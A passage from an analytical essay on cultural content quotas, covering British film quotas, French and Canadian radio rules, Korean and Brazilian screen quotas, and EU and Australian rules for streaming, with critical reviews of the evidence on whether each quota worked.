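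The quota still played some part in the crash. It drew investors into film-making by reserving a share of the market, but it did not guarantee sales for any particular company. It also could not help with exports, which the expensive films depended on.

### A minimum labour cost

Producers and cinema owners had asked for a minimum cost per film as early as 1929. Officials believed cost was the only measure of quality they could administer, though hardly anyone thought it was the best one. Parliament adopted a minimum in the Cinematograph Films Act of 1938. According to the text in the Kinematograph Year Book, a long film counted towards a distributor's quota only if its labour costs were at least £7,500 and £1 a foot. It counted double if those costs reached £22,500 and £3 a foot, and triple if they reached £37,500 and £5 a foot.

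The Act also closed some loopholes. The Board could disregard a salary too large to be genuine, which stopped a producer from reaching the minimum by overpaying a friend. Only films made in the United Kingdom now counted for distributors. The Board could exempt a cheap film from the cost test if it had high entertainment value, and Parliament could let the Board reject a film that passed the test but had too little.

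The extra credit did less to favour expensive films than it might appear. For a film 7,000 feet long, the thresholds work out like this:

| Labour cost | Footage credited | Cost per credited foot |
|---|---|---|
| £7,500 | 7,000 feet | £1.07 |
| £22,500 | 14,000 feet | £1.61 |
| £37,500 | 21,000 feet | £1.79 |

Three films at the minimum labour cost earned as much quota credit as one at the top rate and cost £15,000 less in total, so a distributor that cared only about the quota would still have bought the cheapest films allowed. The extra credit mattered to a company that expected an expensive film to sell, because it then needed fewer British films. MGM did this with *The Citadel* and *Goodbye, Mr. Chips*, which it made at Denham for worldwide release.

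Distributors registered 92 British long films between April 1938 and mid-March 1939, down from 228 in the previous year. Labour costs on the 92 films averaged £3 5s (£3.25) a foot, more than three times the minimum. The President of the Board of Trade told MPs that quality had much improved, as Hansard records. Total spending fell less sharply than the number of films, from perhaps £5 million or more in 1935–36 to an estimated £4.3 million in 1938–39.

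MPs disputed whether this was progress. Some pointed to unemployed studio workers and to cinemas short of films, and one claimed that twice as many good films had been made the previous year. The minister replied that it depended on what one called good, and he blamed the fall in numbers on other circumstances. His explanation was plausible, since the financial crisis came first and Parliament had also lowered the distributors' quota from 20 to 15 per cent. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, but the average cost is hard to explain without the new rule or something like it.

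A minimum set in money also has to be raised when prices rise. By 1944 wartime inflation had eroded the thresholds so much that the government asked Parliament to raise each by half, taking the lowest from £1 to 30 shillings a foot. The war had also left cinemas with too few British films to show. In one year 940 cinemas missed their quota, and the Board could prosecute none of them because the shortage was beyond the cinemas' control (Hansard, 1944).

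### Who loses when the film is bad

The 1927 Act set the same percentages for Gaumont-British and Paramount, but Gaumont-British supplied good films and Paramount supplied quickies. Gaumont-British controlled some 330 cinemas and would have lost customers to rivals showing Hollywood films if its own films were bad. Paramount made its money from American films, and a quickie gave it the right to distribute them whether or not anyone watched the quickie. When a quota sets no minimum quality, it gets decent work only from firms that would themselves lose by supplying bad work, and the firms with the widest profit gap are usually the least likely to lose that way.

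A floor makes the worst films ineligible, but it can't create the talent needed for better ones. John Maxwell, who ran British International Pictures, told the committee in 1936 that talent was scarcer than money. London Films had an expert at its head and ample funds but had made only three films in the previous year, while the law required an American distributor to find 16 or 18. Maxwell thought the Americans would gladly spend the same total on fewer films, and they did roughly that after 1938.

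Maxwell also admitted that the quickies suited producers like him, because they were too bad to take business from his own films. A hundred good ones a year, he said, would have been "rather disastrous". The British industry's trade body had campaigned for a cost test, so his view was not generally shared. But a minimum cost high enough to produce films that audiences liked would have exposed established British studios to serious competition in the market that the quota had reserved for them.

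## What did radio quotas change for listeners and musicians?

Radio audiences are better documented than audiences for films shown under the British quota. Exhibitors could meet that quota by showing quickies in empty cinemas, and little evidence survives of how many people watched them. For radio, monitoring companies log every song, and survey firms estimate how many people are listening each quarter-hour. France and Canada have had radio quotas for decades, so researchers can compare what stations played with what people heard.

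### The French rule

Before 1994, some private French stations gave French-language songs as little as 5 per cent of their airplay. Parliament then required 40 per cent, and half of those songs had to be new releases or come from new artists. In their review of the system for the National Assembly, *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées*, Provendier and Victory (2019) note that private stations get their frequencies free, which is part of the state's justification for regulating them.

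A song counts toward the French quota if more than half of its sung part is in French or a regional language of France. The singer's nationality doesn't matter, so the Belgian singer Angèle's songs in French count, but a French band's songs in English do not. A few extra French words can make a song qualify, and Provendier and Victory gathered that some famous artists know this.

Parliament later created separate quotas for particular kinds of private station. These were the rules in 2019:

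| Type of station | French-language songs | New music | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 40% | Half of the French-language songs | RTL, Chérie FM |
| Musical heritage | 60% | New releases up to 10% of all songs | Nostalgie |
| Young talent | 35% | New artists at least 25% of all songs | NRJ, Skyrock |
| Discovery (since 2016) | 15% | All of the French-language songs | Radio Nova, Oüi FM |

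A station under the general or young-talent rule can have its quota cut by five points if it commits to a more varied playlist.

"New talent" is a loose category. In 2019 artists qualified until they had earned two gold records, each for 50,000 album sales, so an unsuccessful singer could count as new for life. Two established artists could also count as new if they recorded together, and Provendier and Victory suspect this explains some unexpected duets. The regulator has since raised the threshold to two albums with 100,000 sales each, according to *La radio en 2024* (2025), a guide from the Centre national de la musique, France's public body for music.

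The quota applies only during the day and evening, currently from 6:00 to 22:30 on weekdays and starting slightly later at weekends. Songs shorter than two minutes count only if the station plays them in full. The regulator spelled this out because some stations were playing sixty French songs in one burst early in the morning.

The company Yacast supplies the regulator with the play logs. Stations once had to meet the quota every month, but since a 2021 decision the regulator has generally judged them on a quarterly average. Penalties are light. Arcom's *Quotas for French-language songs in the second and fourth quarters of 2023* (2024) records that the regulator sent Radio FG a reminder letter when the station missed its 35 per cent quota in the spring of 2023.

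### What stations played when most people were listening

*Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, a draft paper by Kyle and Niu (2017), uses the same logs to study the 11.5 million songs that 34 national stations played from January 2013 to April 2016. It matches the songs to estimates of each station's audience in every quarter of an hour.

Kyle and Niu wanted to know whether stations play less French music when more people are listening. Comparing airplay with audience size can't answer that, because the music also affects the audience. If French songs drove listeners away, audiences would be smaller during French songs even at a station that scheduled its songs at random. They therefore predicted audience size from the hour, the month and whether it was a weekday or a weekend, assuming that commuters switch on the radio at eight in the morning whatever is playing.

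| | Average minutes per quarter hour | Change in quota hours | Change per unit of log audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-language music | 3.1 | +1.60 | −0.28 |
| English-language music | 6.8 | −1.69 | −0.20 |
| Talk and advertisements | 5.2 | +0.15 | +0.62 |

Stations played about 1.5 more minutes of French-language music per quarter hour when the quota applied (1.4 in another estimate), and this extra music replaced English-language music almost minute for minute. When the audience was about 2.7 times as large, stations cut French-language music by about 10 per cent of its average and English-language music by 3 per cent. Both fell because stations talked and advertised more at busy times.

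The assumption about commuters may not hold, because people at breakfast may want different music from people at midnight. Stations would then change their playlists with the hour even if audiences stayed the same size. Kyle and Niu partly address this by repeating the analysis for quota hours alone, which removes the contrast between day and night, though listeners at 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. may still differ in taste. The results imply that airtime for English-language music hardly changed as audiences grew, while airtime for French-language music fell by a quarter of a minute per unit of log audience.

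The problem with the 1.5-minute figure is that it compares day with night under the same law, rather than France with and without a quota. A station that has to hold back English songs during the day may play more of them at night, which would exaggerate the difference. Fun Radio, for example, played very little French music outside quota hours. Still, some stations played 5 per cent French music before 1994, so the quota very probably raised French airplay a lot.

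The quota for new music had no such effect. Stations played about the same amount of new music during and outside quota hours and generally exceeded the minimum, so the quota did not constrain them.

Kyle and Niu also estimated how many people would have heard French music if every station had played exactly its quota share in every quarter hour. French music on private stations reached a much smaller audience than that, while French music on public stations reached a larger one. This fits the idea that the profit gap drives scheduling, since private stations depend more on advertising. But the comparison also depends on how much French music stations played, not just when they played it. Most stations fell somewhat short of their French quotas, which would have reduced the audience for French music even if they had spread the songs evenly. Several stations with higher quotas played more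 French music than required.

Stations that gained listeners over the period shifted French music away from busy times slightly more than stations that lost listeners. They also changed their output more when the quota applied, adding 1.9 minutes of French music per quarter hour, compared with 0.7 at the stations that lost listeners. Kyle and Niu don't claim that the scheduling caused the gains. If it did, a station that served the quota's purpose would lose listeners to one that only met its formal requirements.

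### From airtime to exposure

Suppose a station's peak hours fill half its airtime and draw 80 per cent of its audience. The station can meet its 40 per cent quota in many ways.

| French songs at peak | French songs off peak | Share of airtime | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 28% |
| 0% | 80% | 40% | 16% |

In the second row, exposure is 0.8 × 20 plus 0.2 × 60, or 28 per cent. The station complies fully, but French songs get less than three-quarters of the exposure the quota seems to guarantee.

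On average, French stations did not go nearly that far. In the example, the audience is four times as large at peak as off peak. By Kyle and Niu's estimate for quota hours, a fourfold increase in audience would reduce French music by about 0.34 minutes per quarter hour, or 11 per cent of its average, while the second row needs a cut of two-thirds. If a station shifted its music only as much as the estimate suggests, people would hear about 3 per cent less French music than if the station had spread it evenly. Some stations surely shifted more than the average, and a rule that counted human-made songs by airtime would let stations do the same. In France, though, scheduling seems to have removed only a small part of the quota's effect.

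### Ten songs and a cap

French stations also saved effort by repeating a few songs. A 2014 report to the culture ministry by Jean-Marc Bordes found that most commercial stations filled the bulk of their quota with about ten titles, and some filled three-quarters of it that way. The stations repeated French songs more often than foreign ones. The few singers they chose did very well, while other French musicians gained little airtime from the quota.

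In 2016 the French Parliament limited how much repeated songs could count towards the quota. Once a station's most-played French songs exceed a certain share of its French airplay, further plays of them don't count. The station can keep playing them, but it must play other French songs to meet the quota.

Provendier and Victory report that afterwards, at four major stations, the number of different French titles rose by 23 to 46 per cent and very heavy repetition of French songs almost disappeared. The ten most-played French songs now generally made up less than half of a station's French airplay.

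The cap did not apply to foreign hits, so stations could still play those as often as they liked. In the first half of 2019, 46 of the 100 most played songs on French radio were in French, up from 33 in 2015, but only two French-language artists were in the top ten, down from three. More French-language musicians got some airtime, but fewer became as familiar as the biggest foreign stars. Some independent record companies disliked the result because they had no foreign hits in their catalogues to make up for the loss.

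Commercial stations unanimously opposed the cap, blaming it for falling audiences and more talk at peak times. Provendier and Victory replied that competition from streaming could explain both changes equally well, and asked for a proper study. If stations did respond to the cap by talking more, they were reducing the total used to calculate the quota, as European television channels had done.

The newest detailed figures, from CNM's *La diversité musicale en radio*, cover 7.6 million plays on 65 stations in 2024. French-language songs made up 23 per cent of the titles and 35 per cent of the plays. Their share of plays was 38 per cent between 6:00 and 22:30 and 30 per cent at night.

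Weighted by the audience for each play, the French-language share was 41 per cent over the whole day, higher than its share of plays. This does not necessarily contradict Kyle and Niu, because the CNM pooled all the stations. A play on a national network reaches far more people than one on a small local station, so the weighted share rises if the big stations play more French music than the small ones, even if each big station avoids it at busy times. The breakfast figures are slightly better evidence of whether stations avoided French music at busy times. From 6:00 to 9:00 the French share of plays was again 38 per cent, so the stations as a group were not holding French songs back from the morning peak.

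Foreign stars still get the most airplay. Only two of the ten most-played artists of 2024, Pierre Garnier and Santa, sang in French. "New talents" accounted for 63 per cent of French-language plays, but that category includes every French-language artist not on a list of 757 established ones.

### Who counts as Canadian

To protect Canadian musicians, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, requires at least 35 per cent of the popular music that a commercial station plays each week to be Canadian. The same minimum applies between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday, which the CRTC's *Revised Commercial Radio Policy* (2022) explains is meant to keep Canadian songs from ending up in off-peak hours. An encyclopaedia article, *Canadian content*, describes FM stations that played blocks of Canadian songs in the early morning or after midnight, leaving the popular hours free for foreign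 ones. Plays after midnight no longer count toward the quota, because the CRTC defines the broadcast day as 6 a.m. to midnight.

The weekday rule is narrower than the French one, but a station can still move Canadian songs from the morning commute to the early afternoon. Stations also got around the quota by stringing popular foreign songs together into montages. The quota is a percentage of musical selections, so a montage presumably helped by making many foreign songs count as fewer selections. The CRTC moved to close that loophole in 2022.

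The CRTC's *The MAPL system* sets out the test for a Canadian song. A song generally needs two of four points:

- **Music:** a Canadian composed all of it.
- **Artist:** the main performer is Canadian.
- **Performance:** the performers recorded it wholly in Canada, or played it live on air there.
- **Lyrics:** a Canadian wrote all of them.

The test gives some odd results. A song that an American singer records in Toronto with a Canadian's lyrics earns two points and counts as Canadian, while a Swedish writer's song that a Canadian singer records in Los Angeles earns only one and does not. A foreigner who has lived in Canada for the previous six months counts as Canadian. Global News' *It's time to update the definition of Canadian content* points out that a song earns a point for being recorded in a Canadian studio but none for having a Canadian producer.

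Collaboration caused more trouble because, under the basic test, a Canadian singer who wrote half of a song with a British partner and recorded it in London would earn only the artist point. The CRTC made an exception for songs recorded after September 1991, which can qualify if the Canadian collaborator gets at least half of the credit for both words and music.

In 2022 the CRTC proposed dropping the performance point, which songs seldom earned and officials could hardly verify, and requiring two of the remaining three points. It also proposed giving a song the music or lyrics point if Canadians wrote at least half of that part. But the four-point test was still in force in September 2025, according to The Wire Report's *Canadian Indigenous creators urge CRTC to regulate streaming* (2025). A year later, *What's the CRTC even doing?* (Cridland, 2026) quoted broadcasters who complained that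 the regulator had still changed nothing.

Stations had to consult several industry sources to find out which songs counted toward the quota, until the CRTC (2026) put the information in one public database that October. The first release covers popular songs, and the CRTC plans to add more.

### Did quotas build an industry?

Most of the groups that wrote to the CRTC during its 2022 review believed the quota had helped create an independent Canadian music industry. Many of them represent musicians or record companies that benefit from the quota, and their belief isn't a measurement of its effect. Canada also makes broadcasters pay into funds for musical talent, so even a clear rise in Canadian recording would not show how much the quota had contributed.

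There is better evidence that some musicians depend on regulated media. The Songwriters Association of Canada told the CRTC that about 80 per cent of its members' domestic distribution, which seems to mean royalty payments, still came from radio and other traditional sources. A lower quota would probably cost those songwriters money, at least at first.

There is less evidence that exposure changed what people choose, as some had hoped. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters wanted the quota cut to 25 per cent, and argued that this would still be two and a half times Canadian music's share of streaming. That implies a streaming share of about 10 per cent, after decades in which radio listeners had heard a much higher proportion of Canadian music. The broadcasters had an interest in a low figure, and nobody knows what the share would have been without the quota. Still, such a low share is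 hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners would learn to prefer domestic music and make the quota unnecessary.

In France the quota seems to have affected some styles of music much more than others. Provendier and Victory heard that a few stations had prompted record companies to make a new kind of French-language music. Skyrock fills its quota easily because French rap is abundant. The Latin music station Latina had to add zouk, a Caribbean style, to find enough songs in French.

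Richardson and Wilkie's model predicted that new domestic bands would crowd into the genres where foreign music was strongest. Dance music is a natural place to test this, but it shows the opposite pattern. According to the CNM, only 7 per cent of the new dance and electronic titles that record companies promoted to French media in 2024 were in French, compared with 77 per cent in both rap and mainstream pop. Many French electronic musicians work in English or without words. The test isn't clean, because French law gives many dance stations a lower quota, which weakens the incentive to produce French-language music for them. Still, the figures suggest that a quota has the most effect where the audience already cares about the protected feature, in this case the language.

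The broadest study, Ferreira and Waldfogel's *Pop internationalism* (2013), covers half a century of trade in popular music among 22 countries. According to Kyle and Niu's summary, it examined how quotas contribute to "home bias", the tendency to favour domestic music, and found that broadcasters offered mainly local music. That finding is evidence against the fear that a few large exporters would wipe out music everywhere else. It is weaker evidence about quotas, because shared language, local fame and familiarity would also produce home bias. To isolate the effect of a quota, researchers would need to compare how domestic music fared after a country introduced or changed one with how it fared in similar countries that did not.

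Provendier and Victory saw the same gap in France. A quarter century after the law, they recommended that the regulator and the CNM find out how much quotas had influenced the production of music and the success of French-language songs.

### What streaming has done

Neither country's radio quota applies to Spotify, Deezer or Apple Music. As listeners move to these services, the quotas cover a smaller share of what they hear, even if every station complies.

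A radio quota affects less of what people hear as they move to streaming. On the Canadian figures, someone who hears 35 per cent Canadian music on the radio and 10 per cent on a streaming service hears 22.5 per cent overall if they split their time equally between the two. If radio falls to a quarter of their time, the figure drops to about 16 per cent. A stricter radio quota could offset some of the loss, but it could also push more listeners towards streaming, a possibility Kyle and Niu raised but did not measure.

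French-language music is in a stronger position. The streaming companies told Provendier and Victory that their French users like it, especially rap and related styles. Szczepanski (2025) reports in *The Centre National de la Musique unveils its annual study* that it gained strength on the platforms in 2024. Radio also remains a mass medium in France, reaching 38.4 million people on an average weekday in 2024, or 68 per cent of those aged 13 and over, although it had lost 700,000 daily listeners since 2023.

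A quota on streaming would be harder to design. A radio station chooses every song its listeners hear. The platforms told Provendier and Victory that about 80 per cent of listening came from users' personal playlists, 10 per cent from the platforms' own editorial playlists and 10 per cent from automated recommendations. If those figures are right, a rule that raised the French share of editorial playlists and recommendations by ten percentage points would directly raise the French share of all listening by only two points. It might do more over time if people added the songs they discovered to their own playlists. Governments also have less leverage over the platforms, which don't need free frequencies from the state and are often foreign.

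Provendier and Victory therefore suggested a voluntary charter for the platforms. Canada is trying to go further with rules that would require streaming services to keep Canadian content available and visible. The United States objected, and the dispute helped end trade talks between the two countries. The CRTC said in August 2026 that it would go ahead, but it had not yet set dates for the proceedings (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*).

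## Did film and television quotas sustain production elsewhere?

### South Korea halves its quota

South Korea's film quota also came under American trade pressure, and the government halved it in 2006. Cinemas had been required to show Korean films on 146 days a year (40 per cent), but from 1 July they had to do so on only 73 (20 per cent), according to *A study on the changes of the Screen quota system* (2006). Brown (2006) explains that the government made the cut to start free trade talks with the United States, and that the cut infuriated Korean filmmakers.

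Korean films suffered no lasting loss of market share after the quota was cut, which suggests that the industry had not depended on it. In the decade or so before 2018, they averaged about 54 per cent of the home market, with peaks above 60 per cent. Frontier Economics' *Stimulating Screen Production Investment* (2024), which the consultancy wrote for Netflix, cites research by the film policy scholar Jimmyn Parc, who found that the cut did no noticeable harm to the domestic market. After the cut, Korean production grew both at home and abroad.

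The cut is a weaker test than it looks, though, because Korean films were already doing well when the government made it. A cinema that sells half its tickets for Korean films will usually show them on more than 40 per cent of days without any law, so the quota probably didn't constrain the average cinema even before 2006. The episode suggests that a mature industry can do without its quota, but it doesn't show whether the quota helped the industry mature in earlier decades.

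Korean cinema stagnated through the 1970s and 1980s while several measures protected it. Parc's research, as summarised by Frontier Economics, found that import quotas did not boost Korean production and that quotas lowered the quality of Korean films. Korea opened its market to foreign distributors in 1987. *Protective Trade Policy and Global Film Market* (Ren, 2011) reports that American films took 80 per cent of box-office revenue the following year. Korean cinema began to recover in the early 1990s.

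That sequence favours the critics of protection, but other conditions changed too. Brown writes that Korea gradually relaxed censorship, which ended when a court ruled it unconstitutional in 1996, and lifted a 1980 ban on media ownership by its large conglomerates. These changes gave filmmakers new subjects and new sources of money. Ren, who worked from American film industry reports, notes that Korea had enforced its quota effectively only since 2000. The boom coincided with more foreign competition, more freedom, more capital and stricter enforcement of the quota, so both critics and supporters of protection can cite it as evidence.

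Two statistical studies support the critics. In *The Effect of Screen Quotas on the Self-Sufficiency Ratio*, Lee and Bae (2004) found that national income, total box-office revenue and investment in production strongly predicted domestic films' share of box-office revenue, but quotas were not a significant predictor. According to Ren, Lee and Bae recorded only whether a country had a quota, so a quota of one week a year counted the same as one of five months. *The Effect of the Korean Screen Quota System on Box Office Performance* found that the Korean quota did not help domestic films even when the government enforced it effectively. Budgets, reviews and the number of screens explained the films' success.

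Both results may understate what quotas do. A screen quota is supposed to work by putting domestic films on more screens, which gives investors a reason to pay for them. Suppose it gives a film 50 extra screens, and each brings in 1,000 viewers. In a statistical model that compares films on the same number of screens, all 50,000 viewers will count as an effect of the screens and none as an effect of the quota. A model that holds investment constant will also leave out any effect the quota has through investment.

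Messerlin and Parc (2017) compare Korea with France. Both countries used import quotas, then screen quotas, then subsidies, but France has subsidised its films intensively since the 1950s, while Korea has spent much less. Korea's success is good evidence that a film industry can prosper without heavy subsidy, but weaker evidence about the effect of screen quotas, because both countries had them.

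Import controls can help some of the films they are meant to restrain. *The impact of protectionism on cultural industries* (Parc, Messerlin and Kim, 2022) found that China's import and screen quotas had created conditions that favoured American films. A small number of Hollywood releases drew large audiences and influenced Chinese society, which the government had wanted to prevent. One plausible reason is that a cap on foreign films leaves each one with fewer foreign rivals and leads importers to fill the few places with blockbusters.

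### Brazil's extra screenings

Brazil has better data than Korea because its film agency, Ancine, requires cinemas to report every screening. *The Effects of Screen Quotas on the Movie Exhibition Market* (Braga Aldighieri Soares, 2022) uses these reports to study 12.8 million screenings at 928 cinemas from 2017 to 2019.

Brazil's first quota, in 1932, required cinemas to show educational shorts before the main film. A 1939 quota for features required one film a year. From 1966 regulators set the quota in days of screening instead of number of films. They later added the *Lei da Dobra*, which stopped a cinema from dropping a Brazilian film while it was still drawing more than a set number of people. Unlike most quotas, this rule protected films that had already found an audience.

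A 2001 law established Brazil's modern quota system. Each year the president set by decree how many days cinemas had to show Brazilian films, and the number of days per screen depended on the cinema's size. Under one schedule, a single-screen cinema had to show them for 28 days a year, while a six-screen cinema had to show them for 63 days on each screen.

Cinemas missed the target in 804 of the 1,632 annual results (49 per cent) in inspectors' records for 2017 and 2018. Medium-sized cinemas, which owed the most days per screen, had the worst record. The largest multiplexes barely met the target, which suggests that the quota affected what they showed.

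In 2019 Brazil had no quota at all, because the outgoing president had not signed the decree.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota in force | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazilian share of screenings | 15.9% | 16.0% | 15.2% |

The Brazilian share fell by less than one percentage point. Some cinemas may have kept following the quota in case the new president restored it, so a permanent repeal might have had a larger effect. Still, most of the Brazilian screenings evidently didn't depend on the quota.

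Braga Aldighieri Soares also compared cinema chains that were required to show Brazilian films for different numbers of days per screen. The thesis assumes that a quota most influences chains that only just comply, since the others either ignore it or would exceed it anyway. Among those chains, higher quotas were associated with more screenings of Brazilian films but no clear rise in ticket sales for them. This is probably because cinemas were already showing the Brazilian films that people wanted to see, and the quota added less popular ones.

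Each extra quota day per screen was associated with about 1.8 per cent more tickets sold for Brazilian films, relative to chains that the quota did not influence. The margin of error runs from a loss of 3 per cent to a gain of nearly 7 per cent, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful gain.

The thesis's finding that quotas also reduced total ticket sales is less reliable. Among the chains that ignored or far exceeded the quota, each extra day was associated with about 5 per cent higher sales, which the quota can hardly have caused. The loss of about 5 per cent at the narrowly compliant chains is measured against that increase, so the two figures imply almost no change in total sales at a chain that exactly met its quota.

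Brazilian films also sold for lower average ticket prices than foreign ones. Braga Aldighieri Soares suspects that cinemas showed them earlier in the day, but nobody has confirmed this. If so, Brazilian cinemas did what British cinemas had done with quickies in the 1930s.

Brazil had plenty of domestic films to show. Of the 2,178 titles in the data, 823 (38 per cent) were Brazilian, but they made up only about 16 per cent of screenings. Public money is one reason there were so many. In 2019 the federal government gave the sector 243 million reais in tax breaks and 500 million in direct funding. In such a system, subsidies pay for production, and the quota mainly affects which films reach a screen.

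### How New Zealand programmes became Australian

Australia required its commercial television stations to fill more than half of their daytime and evening schedules with Australian programmes. In the 1990s, New Zealand producers led by the company Project Blue Sky argued that this broke a trade agreement in which Australia had promised to treat New Zealand's services no worse than its own. Australian law required the broadcasting regulator to act consistently with the country's international obligations. In 1998 the High Court of Australia ruled that the regulator had acted unlawfully, and the regulator changed the rule so that New Zealand programmes also counted towards the quota.

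The percentage stayed the same, but stations could now meet it without commissioning anything in Australia. The right to broadcast a finished programme usually costs far less than a new production, so the change gave stations a cheaper way to meet the quota. A country that adopted a human share could face the same difficulty if a trading partner defined human-made work more loosely and a treaty required equal treatment.

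In November 2025, Australia's Parliament passed a law that requires large streaming services to spend money on local programmes, but doesn't require a set percentage of their programmes to be local.

### The European Union's catalogues

Since 1989 the European Union has required its members to ensure, where practicable, that television channels give European works most of the airtime its quota covers. Channels in small countries found this hard because they had small budgets and few domestic programmes to buy. Frontier Economics cites a 2013 study by Sally Broughton Micova, who found that channels filled the quota with repeats, programmes swapped with other broadcasters and cheap in-house shows. It also cites a 2020 study by Papp, who concluded that the quotas had failed to get European works circulating between countries.

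In 2018 the EU extended the approach to streaming. At least 30 per cent of a service's catalogue must now be European, and the service must give those works prominence. Member states may set higher quotas. France requires services based there to reach 60 per cent. D'Arma and Gangemi, in *(Un)welcome guests*, describe how Italian policymakers set out to adopt a much stricter system than the EU's.

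The 30 per cent requirement applies to titles, so a service can meet it without changing much of what people watch. It could buy the rights to old, obscure European titles, or delete non-European titles that nobody watches, as a television channel might cut foreign programmes. Neither method requires a new production. The duty of prominence is meant to deal with this, but prominence is much harder to measure than the number of titles.

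There is little evidence on the rule's effect. Frontier Economics considers it too early to judge the full effect of rules on streaming. Raul Katz, a telecommunications researcher and consultant, argues in an event notice from Columbia Business School that quotas on titles have not helped domestic production anywhere. He thinks catalogues have become more local mainly because streaming services compete for local audiences. If he is right, the 30 per cent rule may not change what services buy if they would have bought enough European work anyway. To test this, researchers would need to compare catalogues and viewing before and after each country adopted the rule.

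In a Frontier Economics chart of 51 countries, streaming companies spent slightly less per person on original programmes where quotas were stricter. The chart does not adjust for income or language, and its spending totals for 2018 to 2022 include some spending from before national laws put the directive into effect.

The study's three country cases don't settle the matter either. It contrasts France, where the regulator has linked heavy investment duties to rising production costs, with Spain and Colombia, which it presents as more flexible. But the growth it reports for Spain, twice the rate of other European countries, came between 2014 and 2019, before a 2022 law set the country's current duties on streaming services. The study describes Colombia as having no streaming quota in the main text but as having one in a footnote.

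### Studies of many countries

Of the large studies, Ren's is the most favourable to quotas. She scored 78 countries on six kinds of trade barrier and compared the scores with ten measures of film industry performance between 2000 and 2007. Quotas were associated with better results on eight of the ten, including the number of films produced, domestic market share, investment, admissions and the variety of countries that films came from. They had no clear link with exports or piracy. Subsidies came second, with six positive results, but most of those faded over the period. Taxes and limits on foreign investment were generally associated with worse results.

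The scores came from reports by the Motion Picture Association of America, the trade body of the Hollywood studios. Ren read its descriptions of each country's rules, graded them from 1 to 5 for severity, and asked other readers about difficult cases. This is better than recording only whether a quota exists, but a single score had to cover quotas on cinemas, broadcasting, imports, video and hiring. The association may also have described barriers more fully in countries where it had more money at stake. If so, countries with large film markets would have received higher scores, and quotas would have looked more beneficial than they were.

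The results for audiences also depend on the statistical adjustments. In the raw data, countries with stricter quotas had lower cinema attendance and spending. Once Ren allowed for national income and other factors, the relationship became positive. She infers that countries with weak cinema markets tend to adopt quotas, and that the quotas then help. This is reasonable, but it depends on the adjustments having accounted for every other reason those markets were weak.

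Ren also mentions Mexico, where production fell from 100 films a year to four after the country repealed its screen quota in 1994. Mexican film production would probably have suffered under any quota, because the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect that same year and a severe financial crisis began at the end of it. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about quotas by comparing Mexico's decline with Korea's success after 2006.

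Katz and Jung reached the opposite conclusion from Ren. Their 2020 study, which Frontier Economics quotes, associated restrictive audiovisual policies with 10 per cent less film production per head between 2016 and 2018. The EU was still adopting its 30 per cent rule at the end of that period, so the figure can't show the rule's effect. Low production may also have led to the restrictions, since countries that produce few films have more reason to adopt them.

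Frontier Economics estimates that quotas reduce broadcasters' spending on local programmes by 8.2 per cent. Netflix commissioned the study, and because it has to comply with quotas in many countries and would benefit from looser ones, there is reason to examine the method closely. The consultancy sets out that method in a technical annex, *The Relationship Between Content Investment and Policy* (2024).

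The method starts from an index of broadcasting restrictions compiled by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines 86 measures, such as limits on foreign ownership, government control of broadcasters and weak copyright law. Across 27 countries from 2018 to 2022, broadcasters spent less where the index was higher, and the estimated effect of the whole index was −1.455. Three questions about quotas make up 5.65 per cent of the index. Frontier Economics multiplied the two:

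−1.455 × 5.65 per cent = −8.2 per cent.

This calculation doesn't compare countries that have quotas with countries that don't. It assumes that a point on the index does the same damage whether it comes from an airtime quota or from a government that controls the broadcasters, which is hard to believe. China has the highest score, at 0.67, and Portugal has the lowest, at 0.14, even though the EU's television quota applies there. The estimate could be accurate for heavily restricted broadcasting systems and still provide almost no evidence about quotas.

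The 135 observations are also less informative than they sound, because they come from 27 countries observed five times each under nearly constant rules. Frontier Economics acknowledges that the rules barely changed, and for that reason it did not control for each country's permanent characteristics. Those controls would have removed most of the differences it wanted to study. Without them, any lasting national difference, such as a long tradition of drama or a good supply of studios, can be mistaken for an effect of policy.

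### Why the effect is hard to isolate

A simple comparison of countries with and without film quotas can hide a quota's effect. Suppose a small country would make 20 films a year without a quota and makes 25 with one, while a large country that has never needed a quota makes 100. The quota has raised the small country's production by a quarter, but that country still makes 75 fewer films than the large one. Researchers can adjust for population, but it is harder to adjust for whatever else made the small country's government think its industry needed help.

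Market size and income affect spending on local programmes far more than most policies do. In Frontier Economics' model, a country with twice the population spends almost exactly twice as much on local programmes, and spending also rises roughly in proportion to income per head. An error in adjusting for population or income could easily be larger than the effect of a quota.

Language matters nearly as much, because a programme in Spanish, unlike one in Finnish, can sell in some twenty countries. When Frontier Economics dropped its adjustment for Spanish-speaking countries, the estimated effect of the whole index fell from −1.455 to −0.930. By the consultancy's arithmetic, this would reduce the cost of quotas from 8.2 per cent to 5.3. Frontier treats the lower figure as an outlier, but the estimate is not very firm if removing one language adjustment changes it by about a third.

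Subsidies cause a different problem because they are often introduced together with quotas. Brazil's 2001 law created the modern screen quota, new subsidies and tax breaks, and the agency that ran them. When production rises after such a package, we may know how much it rose but not how much of the rise the quota caused. Quotas and subsidies may also depend on each other, because subsidised films need cinemas to show them, and a quota without enough decent films leads to empty seats or to cheap films made quickly to fill it.

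The most convincing evidence comes from differences within one country, where language, taste and subsidies are much the same. Brazil's uneven quotas are the best example so far. Repeals could provide more evidence. Bernier lists Italy's in 1962, Denmark's in 1975, Britain's in 1985 and Switzerland's in 1993, and attributes such repeals partly to outside pressure and partly to the difficulty of applying the rules. Repeals under foreign pressure are especially useful because their timing was not a response to the strength or weakness of the domestic industry.

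On present evidence, quotas often change what firms show, at least a little, but they seldom change what people watch by as much. Their effect on how much film and television a country produces is uncertain. Britain's early quota is the clearest case of a large increase in production, but the industry had almost stopped working when the quota began.

### Who checked, and what lasted

| Quota | What counted | Who checked | How firms got around it | What lasted |
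|---|---|---|---|---|
| British films, 1927 Act | Feet of film | Board of Trade | Quickies, often shown to near-empty cinemas | Studios, trained crews and a minority of popular films |
| British films, 1938 Act | Feet of film above a minimum labour cost | Board of Trade | Films made at the lowest cost allowed | Fewer, better-funded films, until inflation eroded the minimum |
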